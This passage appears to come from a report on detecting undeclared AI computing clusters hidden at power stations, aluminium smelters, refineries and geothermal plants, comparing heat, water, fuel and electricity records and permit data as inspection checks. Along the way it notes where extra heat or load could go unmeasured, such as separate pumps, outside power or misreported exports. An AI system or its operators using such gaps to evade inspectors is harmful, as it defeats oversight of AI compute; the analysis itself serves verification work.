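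The tower needs more makeup water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so the operator drains off some of the concentrated water, called blowdown, before the salts damage the equipment. If the water in the circuit is four times as concentrated as the supply, makeup is 4/3 of evaporation. The cluster then increases a makeup flow of about 1,100 litres a second by up to 55 litres a second, and the blowdown by up to 14.

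A good flow meter can detect a 5% change, but it is hard to know what the flow should have been, because the evaporation ratio varies with temperature and humidity by more than 5% over a year. An inspector would need to compare days with similar weather and the same reactor output. If the cluster had its own small cooling tower, the total flow would still rise by the same amount, but only a meter upstream of both towers would measure the increase.

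### How warm the water can be for AI servers

A cluster can use a station's cooling water only if the water is cool enough for its servers. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, grades liquid-cooled computing equipment by the warmest supply water it accepts, in classes that include 17, 27, 32, 40 and 45 °C. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks accept water at 45 °C, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when he presented them in January 2026 that data centers would not need chillers at that temperature.

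Nearly all cooling water at a power station is cooler than 45 °C. In the examples above, the river station's condenser outlet is at 30 °C and the tower's cooled water is at 33 °C. Toby Craig of the local publication Lake Anna Life reports that North Anna's discharge reached 39.5 °C on 16 July 2026, which would still be within the limit. An inspector therefore can't rule out the discharge side of a condenser as too hot for computers. If a cluster drew on that water, the cluster's heat would appear between the condenser outlet and the outfall, in the third row of the first table.

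Older hardware has stricter cooling requirements. Most H100 servers use fans, and ASHRAE recommends that the air entering such machines stay between 18 and 27 °C. The water that cools the room's air has to be colder than that air. A river at 10 °C could cool it directly, but with a river at 25 °C the operator would need chillers.

A chiller adds the electricity it uses to the heat it moves. A large water-cooled chiller typically moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, so cooling 100 MW of H100s takes another 20 MW, and the site must shed 120 MW. In the worked example, the outfall would warm by 0.6 °C instead of 0.5 °C, and if the station supplied the power, its exports would fall by 12% instead of 10%. The same computing capacity on Rubin chips gives off 62 MW or less and may need no chillers, so a cluster of smuggled H100s could release nearly twice as much heat.

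Even when racks take warm water, the room may need conventional cooling, because in many liquid-cooled designs the memory, power supplies or network switches still heat the air. WHRO's *What we know and don’t know about data center water discharge* (2026), a report from a Virginia public broadcaster, notes that newer closed-loop systems, which recycle their water past the chips, use less water but more energy. Air-cooled chillers are easier to see because they release heat to the air and need fans under open sky. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and beside a river or cooling pond that takes their heat, they may need nothing outside except pipes.

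### Spare capacity and hot weather

According to Garrett, engineers design cooling lakes and towers to let a plant run at full power even in adverse weather, and judge them by the temperature of the water that returns to the plant. The World Nuclear Association notes that the Barakah reactors in the United Arab Emirates needed larger condensers than the Korean units they were modeled on, because the Gulf is about 35 °C and the water at the Korean site is about 27 °C. A cooling system built for adverse weather has spare capacity during most of the year, and an additional 5% of heat would usually fit within it.

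The margin disappears when the water is hot. In an article on how warm cooling water affects nuclear plants, Utility Dive counts 17 occasions in 2019 when an American reactor had to reduce power. Industrial Info Resources describes a 593 MW Xcel Energy reactor that cut its output by about 62% one 19 July, and adds that older once-through plants on northern rivers are among the more vulnerable. Regulators sometimes raise the temperature limit instead. Lydersen reports in *Amid climate concerns, nuclear plants feel the heat of warming water* that the Braidwood plant in Illinois got federal permission for a higher maximum cooling-water temperature.

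A hot river therefore provides a test for a hidden cluster that requires no knowledge of the plant's interior. If the law forbids the worked example's station to discharge water above 35 °C, the station can run at full power without a cluster until the river reaches 25 °C. With a cluster adding 100 MW of heat to the outfall, it has to cut back from 24.5 °C. At 25 °C the outfall can carry only 2,000 MW of heat, including the cluster's 100 MW, so the reactor must drop to 95% power and the generator loses 50 MW of output.

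Grid operators and traders notice when a reactor runs at 95% power during a heat wave, when electricity is expensive, though they would not notice a half-degree change on a thermometer. But plant operators also reduce power early out of caution, and 17 reductions a year across the whole American fleet would give an inspector few chances to compare one station with its own past. A station with plenty of unused pump capacity could also avoid the cut by moving more water.

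### Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna reactors

Several companies openly run or are building computing halls at power stations, with permits, and these sites show how operators cool the halls when they aren't concealing them. The largest is Amazon's campus in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, next to the Susquehanna nuclear station. Amazon plans 15 data centers there on about 1,600 acres, according to Outdoor News' *Data center in Pennsylvania seeks approval to discharge cooling water* (2026). *Amended Testimony* (2026), an objection Eric Epstein filed for the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, puts Amazon's contract at 1,920 MW of the station's 2,500 MW.

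Amazon's campus is next to a large river and a reactor's cooling system but shares neither. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission (2026), the interstate agency that regulates water use there, states that Amazon has not proposed to withdraw water from the river and will mainly use the public supply. In the Altoona Mirror's *Agency OKs data center water permit* (2026), an Amazon spokeswoman says the buildings use outside air for about 98% of the year and use water only in the hottest 2% of hours.

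The permitted volumes confirm that water plays only a small part in the cooling. The Commission first allowed Amazon to consume 60,000 gallons a day for three buildings. Amazon then asked for 277,000 and in March 2026 got 129,000 (about 490,000 litres), which would remove an average of 14 MW of heat if it all evaporated. Amazon expects the whole site to consume about four million gallons a year, enough to remove little more than 1 MW on average. The station's reactors discard about 5,000 MW, and their cooling towers could evaporate up to 2,000 litres a second, compared with fewer than six for the campus at its daily limit.

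An inspector who checked the station's water would therefore find no sign of this campus, although it may become one of the largest data centers in the world. Its heat leaves in moving air. Removing 100 MW takes about 5,500 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C, compared with 2.4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. The fans and openings needed to move that much air are hard to disguise as part of a power station.

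Amazon applied for a permit to discharge used cooling water into the Susquehanna, but the state had not issued it by 17 February 2026. Outdoor News reports that the water would flow "on a continuous, but intermittent basis". The Commission lists discharge to the river as one of three routes for the water, along with reuse on the site and the local sewer. This water is what remains after evaporation, so it carries far less heat than the vapour.

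In a December 2025 letter quoted by Epstein, Amazon asked the Commission to keep its water figures confidential because disclosure "could be used to determine the size and utilization" of its facilities. Amazon had a reason to overstate the danger, and at a site cooled by outside air 98% of the time, the figures would reveal little about utilization during that time. They reveal more about equipment. The Mirror reports that the local water company can supply up to 1.5 million gallons a day, enough to remove 160 MW of heat by evaporation, more than ten times what the Commission's limit would allow.

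The generators are a more direct sign of the scale. Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, the DEP, gave notice that it intended to approve 48 additional emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each, or 132 MW in all. Commercial data centers need backup power and often have rows of diesel engines to supply it. An undeclared cluster might do without backup power, since a training run can stop and resume.

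### A data center that drains into a reactor's lagoon

Amazon's Lake Anna campus in Virginia comes closer to the case that worries inspectors. Craig reports that the state has allowed it to discharge up to 280,000 gallons of cooling water a day into Sedges Creek, at no more than 32 °C, for five years from August 2026. The creek, which Lake Anna Life describes as mostly dry, runs into the first of North Anna's cooling ponds. Virginia DEQ had published the application in its *Public Notice* (2025) and invited comments.

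A data center's water enters a nuclear station's cooling pond but adds too little heat to detect. At the full permitted volume, it carries less than 1 MW of heat, even if it starts as 15 °C well water. On a day like 16 July, it would be cooler than the station's own discharge. According to The Central Virginian's *DEQ responds to concerns over data center discharge*, the state expects much less discharge, with about 350 hours of water cooling a year and 4,000 gallons an hour draining to the creek. Outside air cools the data center the rest of the time, as at Susquehanna.

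The site's layout still shows how outfall thermometers could miss extra heat that did go into the water. In a 2014 filing, BREDL describes two regulated outfalls, one where the condenser water enters the lagoons and another where the lagoons empty into Lake Anna. Sedges Creek joins between them. A thermometer at the first outfall would miss any heat that came down the creek, and one at the second would measure only what was left after the lagoons had cooled the water. With the worked example's flow, a pond of this size would shed between 73% and 94% of the extra heat before the second outfall, reducing a rise of half a degree to about a tenth of a degree or less. North Anna has two reactors and moves more water than that, so somewhat more of the heat would reach the second outfall.

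### Greenidge on Seneca Lake

Greenidge, a small gas-fired power station in New York, sells some of its electricity and uses the rest to mine Bitcoin. New York courts found that its single unit produces 107 MW and that the plant has always used once-through cooling. It draws water from Seneca Lake and returns it to a stream just upstream of the lake. WENY, a local television station, reported about 7,000 mining machines there, drawing 19 MW, and plans for 10,000 more. By November 2025 the plant ran primarily for the miners, according to French and Zhang (2025), *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner*, and a settlement with the state lets it operate for at least five more years.

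Extra heat in the cooling water would be much easier for an inspector to detect here than at a large reactor. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *SPDES Final Permit Modification* (2019) limits the cooling water to 134 million gallons a day, or 5.9 cubic metres a second, about an eighth of the flow in the worked example. If the heat from the computers went into that water, the first 7,000 machines would warm it by 0.8 °C, and computing that used the unit's whole 107 MW would warm it by 4.4 °C. However, Bitcoin machines are usually cooled by fans, and heat that leaves a building as warm air would not reach the outfall.

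Greenidge could discharge a lot of extra heat and still stay within its permit's temperature limits. The permit allows the discharge to be 26 °F (14.4 °C) warmer than the intake in summer and 31 °F (17.2 °C) warmer in winter. At full flow, the summer limit corresponds to about 355 MW of heat. An old 107 MW steam unit that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity and loses 15% up the stack and elsewhere sends only about 170 MW to its condenser. The remaining 185 MW is more heat than all of Greenidge's own electricity could produce.

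That margin shrinks when the pumps slow down. The permit required Greenidge to fit variable-speed drives, which reduce the water it draws in, and at half the flow the unit's own 170 MW would warm the water by about 14 °C. The permit also lets Greenidge use the pumps' operating mode as the record of flow, so the largest uncertainty in any heat estimate would be how closely the pumps match their rated flow. With 170 MW of condenser heat, a 10% error in flow would change the estimate by 17 MW, nearly as much as the 19 MW that the first 7,000 machines drew.

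## Smelters, refineries and geothermal fields as hosts

A power station's heat balance is simple because heat comes from one source, electricity leaves through a few meters, and most of the waste heat leaves through a single cooling system. Industrial sites rarely have that layout. A smelter loses most of its heat to the air, a refinery releases heat from dozens of places, and a geothermal plant returns part of its heat underground. An inspector can still detect an undeclared cluster at such a site if the site's output determines fairly closely how much energy it should use. Output is a good guide to energy use in aluminium production but a poor one in oil refining.

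### Aluminium smelters

A smelter makes aluminium by dissolving alumina, a white powder extracted from bauxite ore, in a molten bath at about 960 °C and passing a large direct current through it. The baths sit in hundreds of steel tanks, called cells, in long halls. The cells are connected in series, so the same current runs through all of them.

An aluminium smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year and uses 14 MWh of electricity per tonne draws about 800 MW on average. About 6.3 MWh per tonne goes into splitting the alumina and heating the materials, which leaves around 440 MW to escape as heat. Much of it passes through the walls of the cells. This heat loss is needed to keep a crust of electrolyte frozen on the inside, which protects the steel from the melt. The heat warms the air in the hall and rises through vents in the roof. Most of the rest leaves in the exhaust gas, which fans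 draw from the cells through filters.

Very little of a smelter's heat needs to reach water. Freezing and cooling 500,000 tonnes of metal a year gives up about 17 MW. The rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current into direct current, lose perhaps 1% to 2% of the power, or 8 to 16 MW. If water carried off all of this heat, the discharge would be at most about 33 MW. A 100 MW water-cooled cluster would raise it to about 130 MW, so an inspector who found a smelter sending that much heat into a river would want an explanation. The explanation could be innocent, because some coastal smelters wash their exhaust gas with seawater, which picks up part of the heat, and many smelters have their own power station next door with a much larger discharge.

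The electricity bill is the better check, because it works wherever the cluster's heat goes. A 100 MW cluster on the smelter's supply adds:

100 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 500,000 tonnes = 1.75 MWh per tonne

The smelter would then appear to use 15.75 MWh per tonne instead of 14. Modern smelters use roughly 13 to 15 MWh, so 15.75 would be unusually high for a new plant. Some old smelters do use that much, and there an inspector would have to compare the figure with the plant's own past consumption. A 10 MW cluster adds only 0.18 MWh per tonne, or 1.25%, which could be mistaken for the effect of ageing cells.

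Published averages are of limited help here. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* gives electricity use per tonne only for whole regions, based on voluntary company reports. Producers in Iran, Malaysia and North Korea, among others, do not report. For China, which makes more than half of the world's aluminium, the institute uses estimates or sources outside the industry. Its figures also stop where liquid metal leaves the cell, so they exclude the casting shop and the plant that makes the carbon anodes, both of which a site's main electricity meter usually includes. At a smelter of this size, wrongly including or excluding 0.1 MWh per tonne causes an error of nearly 6 MW.

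An inspector with access to the rectifiers could do much better. The institute publishes one figure for the alternating current that smelting draws, including rectifier losses and equipment such as pollution controls, and another for only the direct current that reaches the cells. If these are 14 and 13.2 MWh per tonne, the difference of 0.8 MWh amounts to 46 MW across the plant. A 100 MW cluster connected ahead of the rectifiers would increase the difference to 146 MW, and a 10 MW cluster would increase it by about a fifth. The same arithmetic applied to a power station's own use of electricity.

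Inspectors can also check the production figure against the direct current. A cell makes about 8 kilograms of metal a day for every thousand amperes, minus a few per cent lost in the process. A cell running at 400,000 amperes makes about 3 tonnes a day, so producing 500,000 tonnes a year takes some 450 cells. Inspectors can count the cells on site or estimate the number roughly from the length of the halls in a satellite photograph.

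Alumina deliveries provide another check, because a tonne of aluminium takes a little over 1.9 tonnes of alumina. If a smelter with a 100 MW cluster claimed to use the normal 14 MWh per tonne, it would have to report about 63,000 tonnes of metal a year that it had not made and about 120,000 tonnes of alumina that it had not received.

Smelters also draw power very steadily. If the cells shed much more or less heat than they were designed to, the protective crust melts or the bath freezes, so large modern plants can usually vary their power by only about 5% either way, or 40 MW for the example smelter. A lasting increase of 100 MW without new cells would be well outside that range. The complete conversion that Scher and colleagues wanted inspectors to rule out would be easy to recognise, since the site would buy electricity and ship no metal. The calculation per tonne covers the harder case,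 in which part of the plant is still making aluminium.

### Refineries

An oil refinery boils crude oil to separate it into fractions, breaks the heavy fractions into lighter ones and removes the sulphur. Nearly every step heats a stream and then cools it. *EU refinery energy systems and efficiency* (Bourgeois, Ahmann and colleagues, 2012), a report for the European oil companies' association Concawe, gives the energy use of the EU's 96 mainstream refineries as nearly 50 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year, about 7% of the energy in the crude they process. That averages roughly 690 MW per refinery, compared with about 9,900 MW in the incoming crude. Some of the 690 MW ends up as chemical energy in the products, and the rest leaves as heat.

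Waste heat leaves a refinery in many ways. A medium-sized refinery may have 15 to 20 fired heaters, whose exhaust goes up chimneys. Chemical Engineering's *Waste heat recovery methods and technologies* describes how vapours from the distillation columns, at 100 to 200 °C, usually give up their heat in fin-fan coolers, which are banks of finned tubes in the open air with large fans blowing across them. Cooler streams go to cooling towers. Flares burn gas that the refinery cannot use or has to release in an emergency, so their heat can change within minutes. Bourgeois and colleagues add that some refineries have surplus low-pressure steam, often seasonally, which they may vent.

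To close a heat balance, an inspector would have to measure all of these, including the air coolers, which have no pipe to put a meter on. The cooling towers are the most natural place for a cluster's heat, and its temperature would not distinguish it from the site's own. *Heat pumps in the process industry*, a study of whether one refinery's waste heat could warm a town, starts from 37 °C process water that the site currently sends to cooling towers. Water from a liquid-cooled data center can be about that warm.

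Standard values for each processing unit are too broad to fill the gaps. *Refining of Mineral Oil and Gas* (2015), an EU reference document, lists typical consumption for refinery equipment. A catalytic cracker, the unit that turns heavy oil into petrol, uses between 5 and 20 cubic metres of cooling water for each tonne of feed, and the water warms by 17 °C. For one cracker in the document, which processes 2.35 million tonnes a year, the cooling water could carry between 27 and 106 MW of heat. The uncertainty about this one unit is nearly as large as the cluster's heat output.

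#### Why the fuel side does not settle it

An inspector can compare a power station's heat with the fuel its operator bought, but a refinery makes most of its own fuel, which no supplier meters. In the 37 European refineries that Bourgeois and colleagues follow, purchased gas, electricity and steam supplied only about a quarter of the energy used in 2010. The rest came mainly from leftover process gas, heavy liquids, and coke that forms on the cracker's catalyst and burns off inside the unit.

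An inspector could instead subtract the energy in the products from the energy in the crude. But the difference is only 7% of the total, so a 1% error in measuring the crude would change the result by about 100 MW.

Throughput alone doesn't determine a refinery's energy use either. A simple refinery that only distils and cleans its products uses 3% to 4% of the energy in its crude, a complex one typically 7% to 8%, and a few as much as 10%. At an average-sized refinery, each percentage point is again about 100 MW. To account for these differences, the industry uses the Energy Intensity Index, which the consultancy Solomon Associates developed. Solomon assigns each type of processing unit a standard energy use per tonne, multiplies it by the tonnes the unit processed, and adds up the results. The index is the refinery's actual energy use divided by that total.

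A 100 MW cluster would raise the average refinery's energy use by about 14%, and by more if the refinery burned fuel to generate the electricity. European refineries took 18 years to improve their index by 10%, so a jump of that size at one refinery would need explaining. A 10 MW cluster would add about 1.4%, which would probably go unnoticed. To check the index, inspectors would need Solomon's standard factors and the throughput of every unit. The index leaves out energy that the refinery exports. About 20 European refineries sell significant amounts of heat, often to a neighbouring chemical plant, and some sell electricity. If the accounts listed a cluster's supply as a sale, the index would not change, so inspectors would also have to match each sale to a real customer.

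#### Water and electricity at a refinery

Refineries use less cooling water than power stations, so extra heat in the water is easier to detect. *2022 Survey of Effluent Quality and Water Use at European Refineries* (Vaiopoulou, Mianzan and Davidson, 2025) covers 48 sites. Thirteen had once-through cooling and together used about 1.1 billion cubic metres of water a year, almost all of it salty. That averages 2.7 cubic metres a second per site, a flow that 100 MW of added heat would warm by 9 °C, compared with half a degree at the example reactor. A few Northern European sites account for much of the total, so most of the others have smaller flows, which would warm even more.

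Cooling towers are more common. The 48 refineries lost about 131 million cubic metres of fresh water in 2022 to evaporation and other causes, an average of 86 litres a second each. A 100 MW cluster on a refinery's towers would evaporate up to another 41 litres a second, nearly half the average refinery's loss. Losses again vary widely, and one refinery in Central or Eastern Europe reported a very large loss from its cooling system.

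Refineries' water records are less reliable than a power station's. Refineries reported reusing 85 million cubic metres of water, but after looking at the sites' own flow diagrams, Vaiopoulou and colleagues thought 49.5 million more likely. Some refineries didn't know how much water went into and out of a particular use, so they estimated the loss instead. The survey also needed a rule for sites whose figures showed them discharging more fresh water than they took in. A loss of 41 litres a second would be hard to miss on a good meter but could go unnoticed in records this unreliable.

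I would expect electricity to be a more useful record than heat at most refineries.

Bought electricity made up about 7% of the energy used in the group of 37. For an average refinery, that comes to about 20 MW electric, assuming 40% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity. A 100 MW cluster on the same grid connection would multiply those purchases by six. If the refinery generated the power itself, its fuel use would rise by 200 MW or more. It would have to buy most of that fuel, because few refineries have spare fuel gas.

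### Geothermal plants

A geothermal plant drives its turbines with heat from rock a kilometre or more underground. Wells bring up a mixture of steam and very hot water. In a common design, a separator sends the steam to the turbine and the water, or brine, back down other wells. After leaving the turbine, the steam condenses, usually with the help of a wet cooling tower.

These plants are inefficient because their steam is much cooler than a boiler's. *Efficiency of geothermal power plants*, a review of 94 plants, finds an average of 12%. It uses this definition:

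η = E ÷ (m × h)

E is the electricity in kilowatts, m is the mass of fluid the wells deliver, in kilograms per second, and h is the fluid's enthalpy, or heat content, in kilojoules per kilogram. The heat input on the right-hand side takes the place of the fuel in a power station's balance.

At 12% efficiency, a geothermal plant that exports 100 MW of electricity draws about 830 MW of heat from the ground and must reject 730 MW. If each kilogram of fluid carries 1,400 kilojoules, the wells must deliver about 600 kilograms a second. Roughly a third of the fluid turns to steam in the separator. The cooling tower releases about 460 MW of the rejected heat, and the brine carries about 270 MW back underground.

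A 10 MW cluster running on electricity from a 100 MW geothermal plant would cut the plant's exports by 10% but add only about 2% to the heat leaving its cooling tower. Checking exports is therefore a much better way to find a hidden cluster than measuring heat, and the advantage is greater than at a reactor. A 100 MW cluster would use all of the plant's output, and the world's geothermal fields average only about 80 MW of generating capacity each.

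If the operator opened more wells to keep exports steady, the cluster would show up in the flow records. Each additional megawatt of electricity takes 8.3 MW of heat from the ground, or about 6 kilograms of fluid a second. A 10 MW cluster would need about 60 kilograms more a second, a tenth of the plant's normal flow.

It is less clear how far an inspector could trust the flow records. A coal station's fuel supplier keeps its own invoices, but a geothermal operator buys no fuel, so the only record of the heat input comes from the operator's own instruments. Steam and water are hard to meter while mixed, so operators generally measure them after the separator. A 5% error in the heat input is 42 MW, more than the heat from a 10 MW cluster with an outside power supply. The wells also change over the years as reservoir pressure falls and the proportion of steam shifts.

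A 10 MW cluster would lower the example plant's apparent efficiency from 12% to 10.8%, which is unremarkable for a geothermal plant. Comparing the plant with others would not help much, because the efficiencies in the review range from 1% at Chena Hot Springs in Alaska, where the water is only 73 °C, to 20.7% at Darajat in Indonesia. As with an old smelter, the inspector needs the plant's own record from before the cluster was installed.

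Reinjection, the return of brine to the reservoir, could also carry a cluster's heat underground, out of sight from the surface. Inspectors would have to measure flow and temperature at the injection wells as well as at the cooling tower. The cluster's heat would be fairly conspicuous at the wells. The brine is far too hot to cool chips, so the cluster would need its own water, 240 kilograms a second to carry off 10 MW with a 10 °C rise. Adding that water to about 400 kilograms of brine a second would increase the injected flow by 60% and cool it sharply.

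A geothermal plant's cooling tower is harder to check than a conventional power station's. Many geothermal plants top up their towers with their own condensed steam, so there may be no outside water supply to meter. A 10 MW cluster cooled by the tower would evaporate up to 4 kilograms more of the condensed steam per second, leaving that much less to reinject.

Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, openly planned a large data center beside a geothermal field in Kenya. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya* describes a campus at Olkaria that would start at 100 MW and possibly expand to 1,000 MW. The state-owned company KenGen runs four geothermal plants there with a capacity of over 700 MW. According to Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026), the site is on KenGen's land, in a 342-hectare industrial park that KenGen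 set up to bring industrial firms close to its geothermal supply. An inspector at such a park could not treat a new building with a heavy power cable as suspicious in itself.

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that the project is unlikely to go ahead after President William Ruto blamed inadequate power capacity. According to ThinkGeoEnergy's *Kenya suspends plans for Microsoft’s geothermal powered data centre*, Ruto said the full campus would need about 1,000 MW, while the whole country has 3,000 MW installed. Even the first 100 MW would have taken a seventh of Olkaria's capacity. Where electricity is that scarce, the grid operator would probably notice a missing 100 MW before anyone measured a hidden data center's heat.

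### The hosts compared

The table compares these sites with the example reactor. The refinery is an average European one, and the last column assumes that a 100 MW cluster runs on the host's own electricity supply.

| Host plant | Heat released | Where the heat goes | Independent check on energy use | Effect of a 100 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 1,000 MW electric | 2,000 MW | River, sea or pond, or vapour from towers | Good: reactor heat against metered exports | Exports fall 10% |
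| Aluminium smelter, 500,000 tonnes a year | 440 MW | Air, from cell walls and exhaust gas | Good: electricity per tonne, backed by cell current and alumina deliveries | Electricity per tonne rises 12.5% |
| Oil refinery, average European size | Up to 690 MW | Chimneys, air coolers, cooling towers, flares, sometimes the sea | Poor for heat, better for purchased electricity | Energy use rises 14% or more |
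| Geothermal plant, 100 MW electric | 730 MW | About 460 MW to the air and 270 MW underground | Fair: well flow and enthalpy, from the operator's own meters | Exports fall to zero |

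## Permits and published records of cooling water

Environmental regulators already require power stations and large factories to record much of the data needed for a heat balance. In the United States many of these records are public, so a verifier could search them for signs of an undeclared cluster before anyone inspected a site. Operators usually have to report the temperature and flow of the water they discharge. Some also report the intake temperature, the heat discharged and the water consumed, which evaporates instead of returning to its source.

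Some of the figures in these records come from thermometers and flow meters. The heat is always calculated, and a cluster affects the result only if it changes one of the inputs.

### Measured and calculated heat

Suppose a 100 MW cluster is added to the reactor site in the worked example, raising its heat discharge from 2,000 MW to 2,100 MW. Someone could get a figure for the total in at least four ways.

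| Source of the heat figure | Result if the station powers the cluster | Result if the power comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Measured flow and temperature rise, covering all the site's water | 2,100 MW | 2,100 MW |
| Measured fuel heat minus metered exports | 2,100 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Exports multiplied by a standard two megawatts of heat per megawatt | 1,800 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Rated pump flow multiplied by the design temperature rise | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |

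Only the first method counts the cluster's heat in both cases, because it uses readings taken in the water. The second counts it only if the cluster's electricity is missing from the exports. An operator who subtracted the generator's 1,050 MW output instead of the exports would get 1,950 MW with or without the cluster. The third method is misleading when the station powers the cluster, because exports fall to 900 MW and the calculated discharge falls by 200 MW, while the actual discharge rises by 100 MW.

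If an operator leaves a load out of the inputs, the calculated heat figure will omit it too, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omission. A published heat figure is therefore useful to an inspector only if the inspector knows how it was obtained. In this section, "measured" heat means heat determined by the first method, and "calculated" heat means heat determined by any of the others.

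### Discharge permits in the United States

The Clean Water Act requires a site that discharges through a pipe into a river, lake or sea to have a National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) permit. The operator takes its own readings and sends them to the regulator in discharge monitoring reports, usually every month, and knowingly filing a false report is a crime. The federal Environmental Protection Agency publishes many of these reports in an online database.

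The contents vary from permit to permit. At Greenidge, where the pumps' operating mode can serve as the record of flow, a heat estimate from the reports would combine measured temperatures with a calculated flow. The estimate would include heat from a cluster that warmed the station's own cooling water, but it would miss heat from a cluster that pumped its own water into the same outfall at the same temperature, because the flow record would not change.

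Some permits limit the heat discharged per hour. One operator might calculate that heat from water readings and another from the plant's output, and both would report it in the same units. An inspector would have to read the permit's monitoring conditions to tell which method each operator used.

### The dispute over Ohio's data center permit

In October 2025, Ohio's environmental agency, Ohio EPA, proposed a general permit specifically for data centers. A general permit sets the same conditions for a whole class of sites. An operator covered by one files a notice, whereas an individual permit goes through its own review and public comment.

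The Environmental Law & Policy Center (2026) and other groups filed a joint objection in January to Ohio EPA's proposed statewide permit for data center water discharge. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio EPA scraps rule to permit data center discharge into waterways* reports over 7,000 comments in total. The agency dropped the proposal on 21 July 2026 and will continue to issue individual permits. According to WOWO's *Ohio EPA Rejects Statewide Data Center Water Discharge Permit*, the agency says these permits will follow the same environmental standards.

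Ohio EPA's abandoned draft, *General Permit Authorization for Discharges from Data Center Facilities*, would have required operators to monitor the temperature and flow of their discharge continuously. They would have had to report each day's flow and highest temperature, and file a report every month even if they had discharged nothing. The draft set no temperature limit and did not require regular intake temperature data or a heat load.

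Calculating the heat in a discharge requires the intake temperature. A discharge of one cubic metre a second at 30 °C carries 42 MW if the intake water is at 20 °C, but only 21 MW if it is at 25 °C. An inspector could take the intake temperature from a nearby river gauge, but the daily maximum discharge temperature would still overstate the average.

The draft also excluded the sites that would matter most to a verifier. It did not cover discharges that needed a thermal load limit or a maximum temperature, or sites that took two million gallons or more a day from surface water. Two million gallons a day is 88 litres a second, which carries only 3.7 MW at a temperature rise of 10 °C. The draft also did not cover the wastewater of a power station on the same site, so a data center that openly shared a power station's outfall would have come under the station's own permit.

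#### Estimating heat from the salt in the water

Most of a data center's heat would not be in the discharged water. According to an Ohio Chamber of Commerce report quoted in Farm and Dairy, about 80% of the cooling water evaporates. At that share, a data center that removes 100 MW of heat by evaporation turns 41 litres of water a second into vapour and drains about 10 litres. If the drained water is 15 °C warmer than the supply, it carries about 0.65 MW, less than 1% of the heat.

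The draft did include a measurement that could have revealed the other 99%. Operators would have had to measure the dissolved solids in the discharge every week. If 80% of the water evaporates, the salts left behind make the rest five times as salty as the supply. Let n be the ratio of the two concentrations. Then:

evaporation = (n − 1) × discharge

If the discharge is five times as salty as the supply (n = 5) and flows at 10.3 litres a second, evaporation is 41 litres a second, which corresponds to 100 MW of heat. All the inputs are measured in the water, so the result would include any load that shared the tower, declared or not. The method also needs the salt content of the supply, which a public water utility could provide. It fails if the operator treats the water to remove salts or if rainwater dilutes the discharge.

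Few data centers would have filed these reports. In *Ohio EPA drops plan to permit data center discharge into lakes, rivers* (Donaldson, 2026), Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes says that only one data center in Ohio may discharge directly into fresh water. WOWO cites an industry tracking site that lists nearly 240 facilities in the state. Most send their water to sewage treatment works. That may suit a verifier better, because the works is a separate organisation that can keep its own record of what arrives.

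*Data Center Developments and NPDES Permitting Considerations* (Ariss, 2026), a presentation by Ohio EPA's permit manager, covers these indirect discharges and the temperature and dissolved solids of cooling water. It also lists power generation on the data center's own site, which suggests that regulators expect more computing and generation to share a location.

Ohio has a general permit for cooling water that does not touch the product or process. Ohio EPA bases eligibility partly on how low the flow in the receiving stream can fall. These permits are meant to protect streams, and a regulator can often do that without knowing how much heat a site produces.

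### The cooling tables of Form EIA-923

American power station operators also report their cooling water to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), on Forms EIA-860 and EIA-923. EIA publishes the results in yearly spreadsheets that match cooling systems with boilers and generators. *An Operationally Plausible Thermoelectric Power Plant Water Use Dataset* (Sjöstedt, Rushforth and colleagues, 2026) combines the monthly records for 2014 to 2024. These records include the average and maximum temperatures at the intake and discharge, the volumes withdrawn, discharged and consumed, and the hours each cooling system ran.

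Anyone can calculate a heat figure by multiplying the flow by the temperature rise, but operators may report either measured or estimated flows, with a code for the method. An estimate might be the pumps' rated flow multiplied by their running hours. That estimate would not change if a cluster added water through its own pumps. The 2026 dataset also has a field for the temperature method, but it is empty in 47% of the records.

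The form's data used to have larger gaps. For 2008, operators reported 1,526 cooling structures at 729 plants but gave both withdrawals and discharges for only 74% of them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Freshwater Use by U.S. Power Plants* (2019). Peer and Sanders (2016) judged in *Characterizing cooling water source and usage patterns across US thermoelectric power plants* that clearer instructions and definitions had since improved the data markedly.

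For a cluster on the station's own supply, the electricity columns of the same form are more useful than the water columns. Operators report gross generation, which is what the generators produce, and net generation, which leaves out the station's own use. If the operator in the worked example counted a 100 MW cluster as the station's own use, the reported gap between gross and net would triple, as described earlier. If the operator instead reported the usual 1,000 MW net, the grid would receive 100 MW less than reported, or 72,000 MWh less over a 30-day month. An inspector could check for this by comparing the report with the grid operator's own meter readings.

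### Hourly fuel heat from stack monitors

Operators of most American fossil-fuel generating units above 25 MW must continuously monitor the air pollution from their stacks. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes hourly figures for each unit, including the heat from the fuel burned and the gross electrical output. At a coal unit, instruments measure the flow of gas up the stack and its carbon dioxide content. Each fuel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide per unit of heat, so the heat can be calculated from these two readings. Operators of gas units usually meter the fuel instead.

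This fuel figure is also calculated, but not from the electricity output, so an operator could not keep it steady by reporting normal exports. If a coal station burned another 300 MW of fuel to feed a 100 MW cluster and maintain its exports, as in the earlier example, the hourly fuel heat would rise by 10%.

The monitors do not measure heat in the cooling water. An analyst has to calculate it by subtracting the electricity and the stack losses from the fuel heat, the second method in the table. The result would omit heat from a cluster on outside power, however accurate the monitors were. Reactors have no stack and burn no metered fuel, so this record does not exist for the largest once-through stations. Their published fuel heat has to come from reactor power or from electricity output. If it comes from output and a standard heat rate, the error in the table's third row applies.

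### The US Geological Survey's heat budgets

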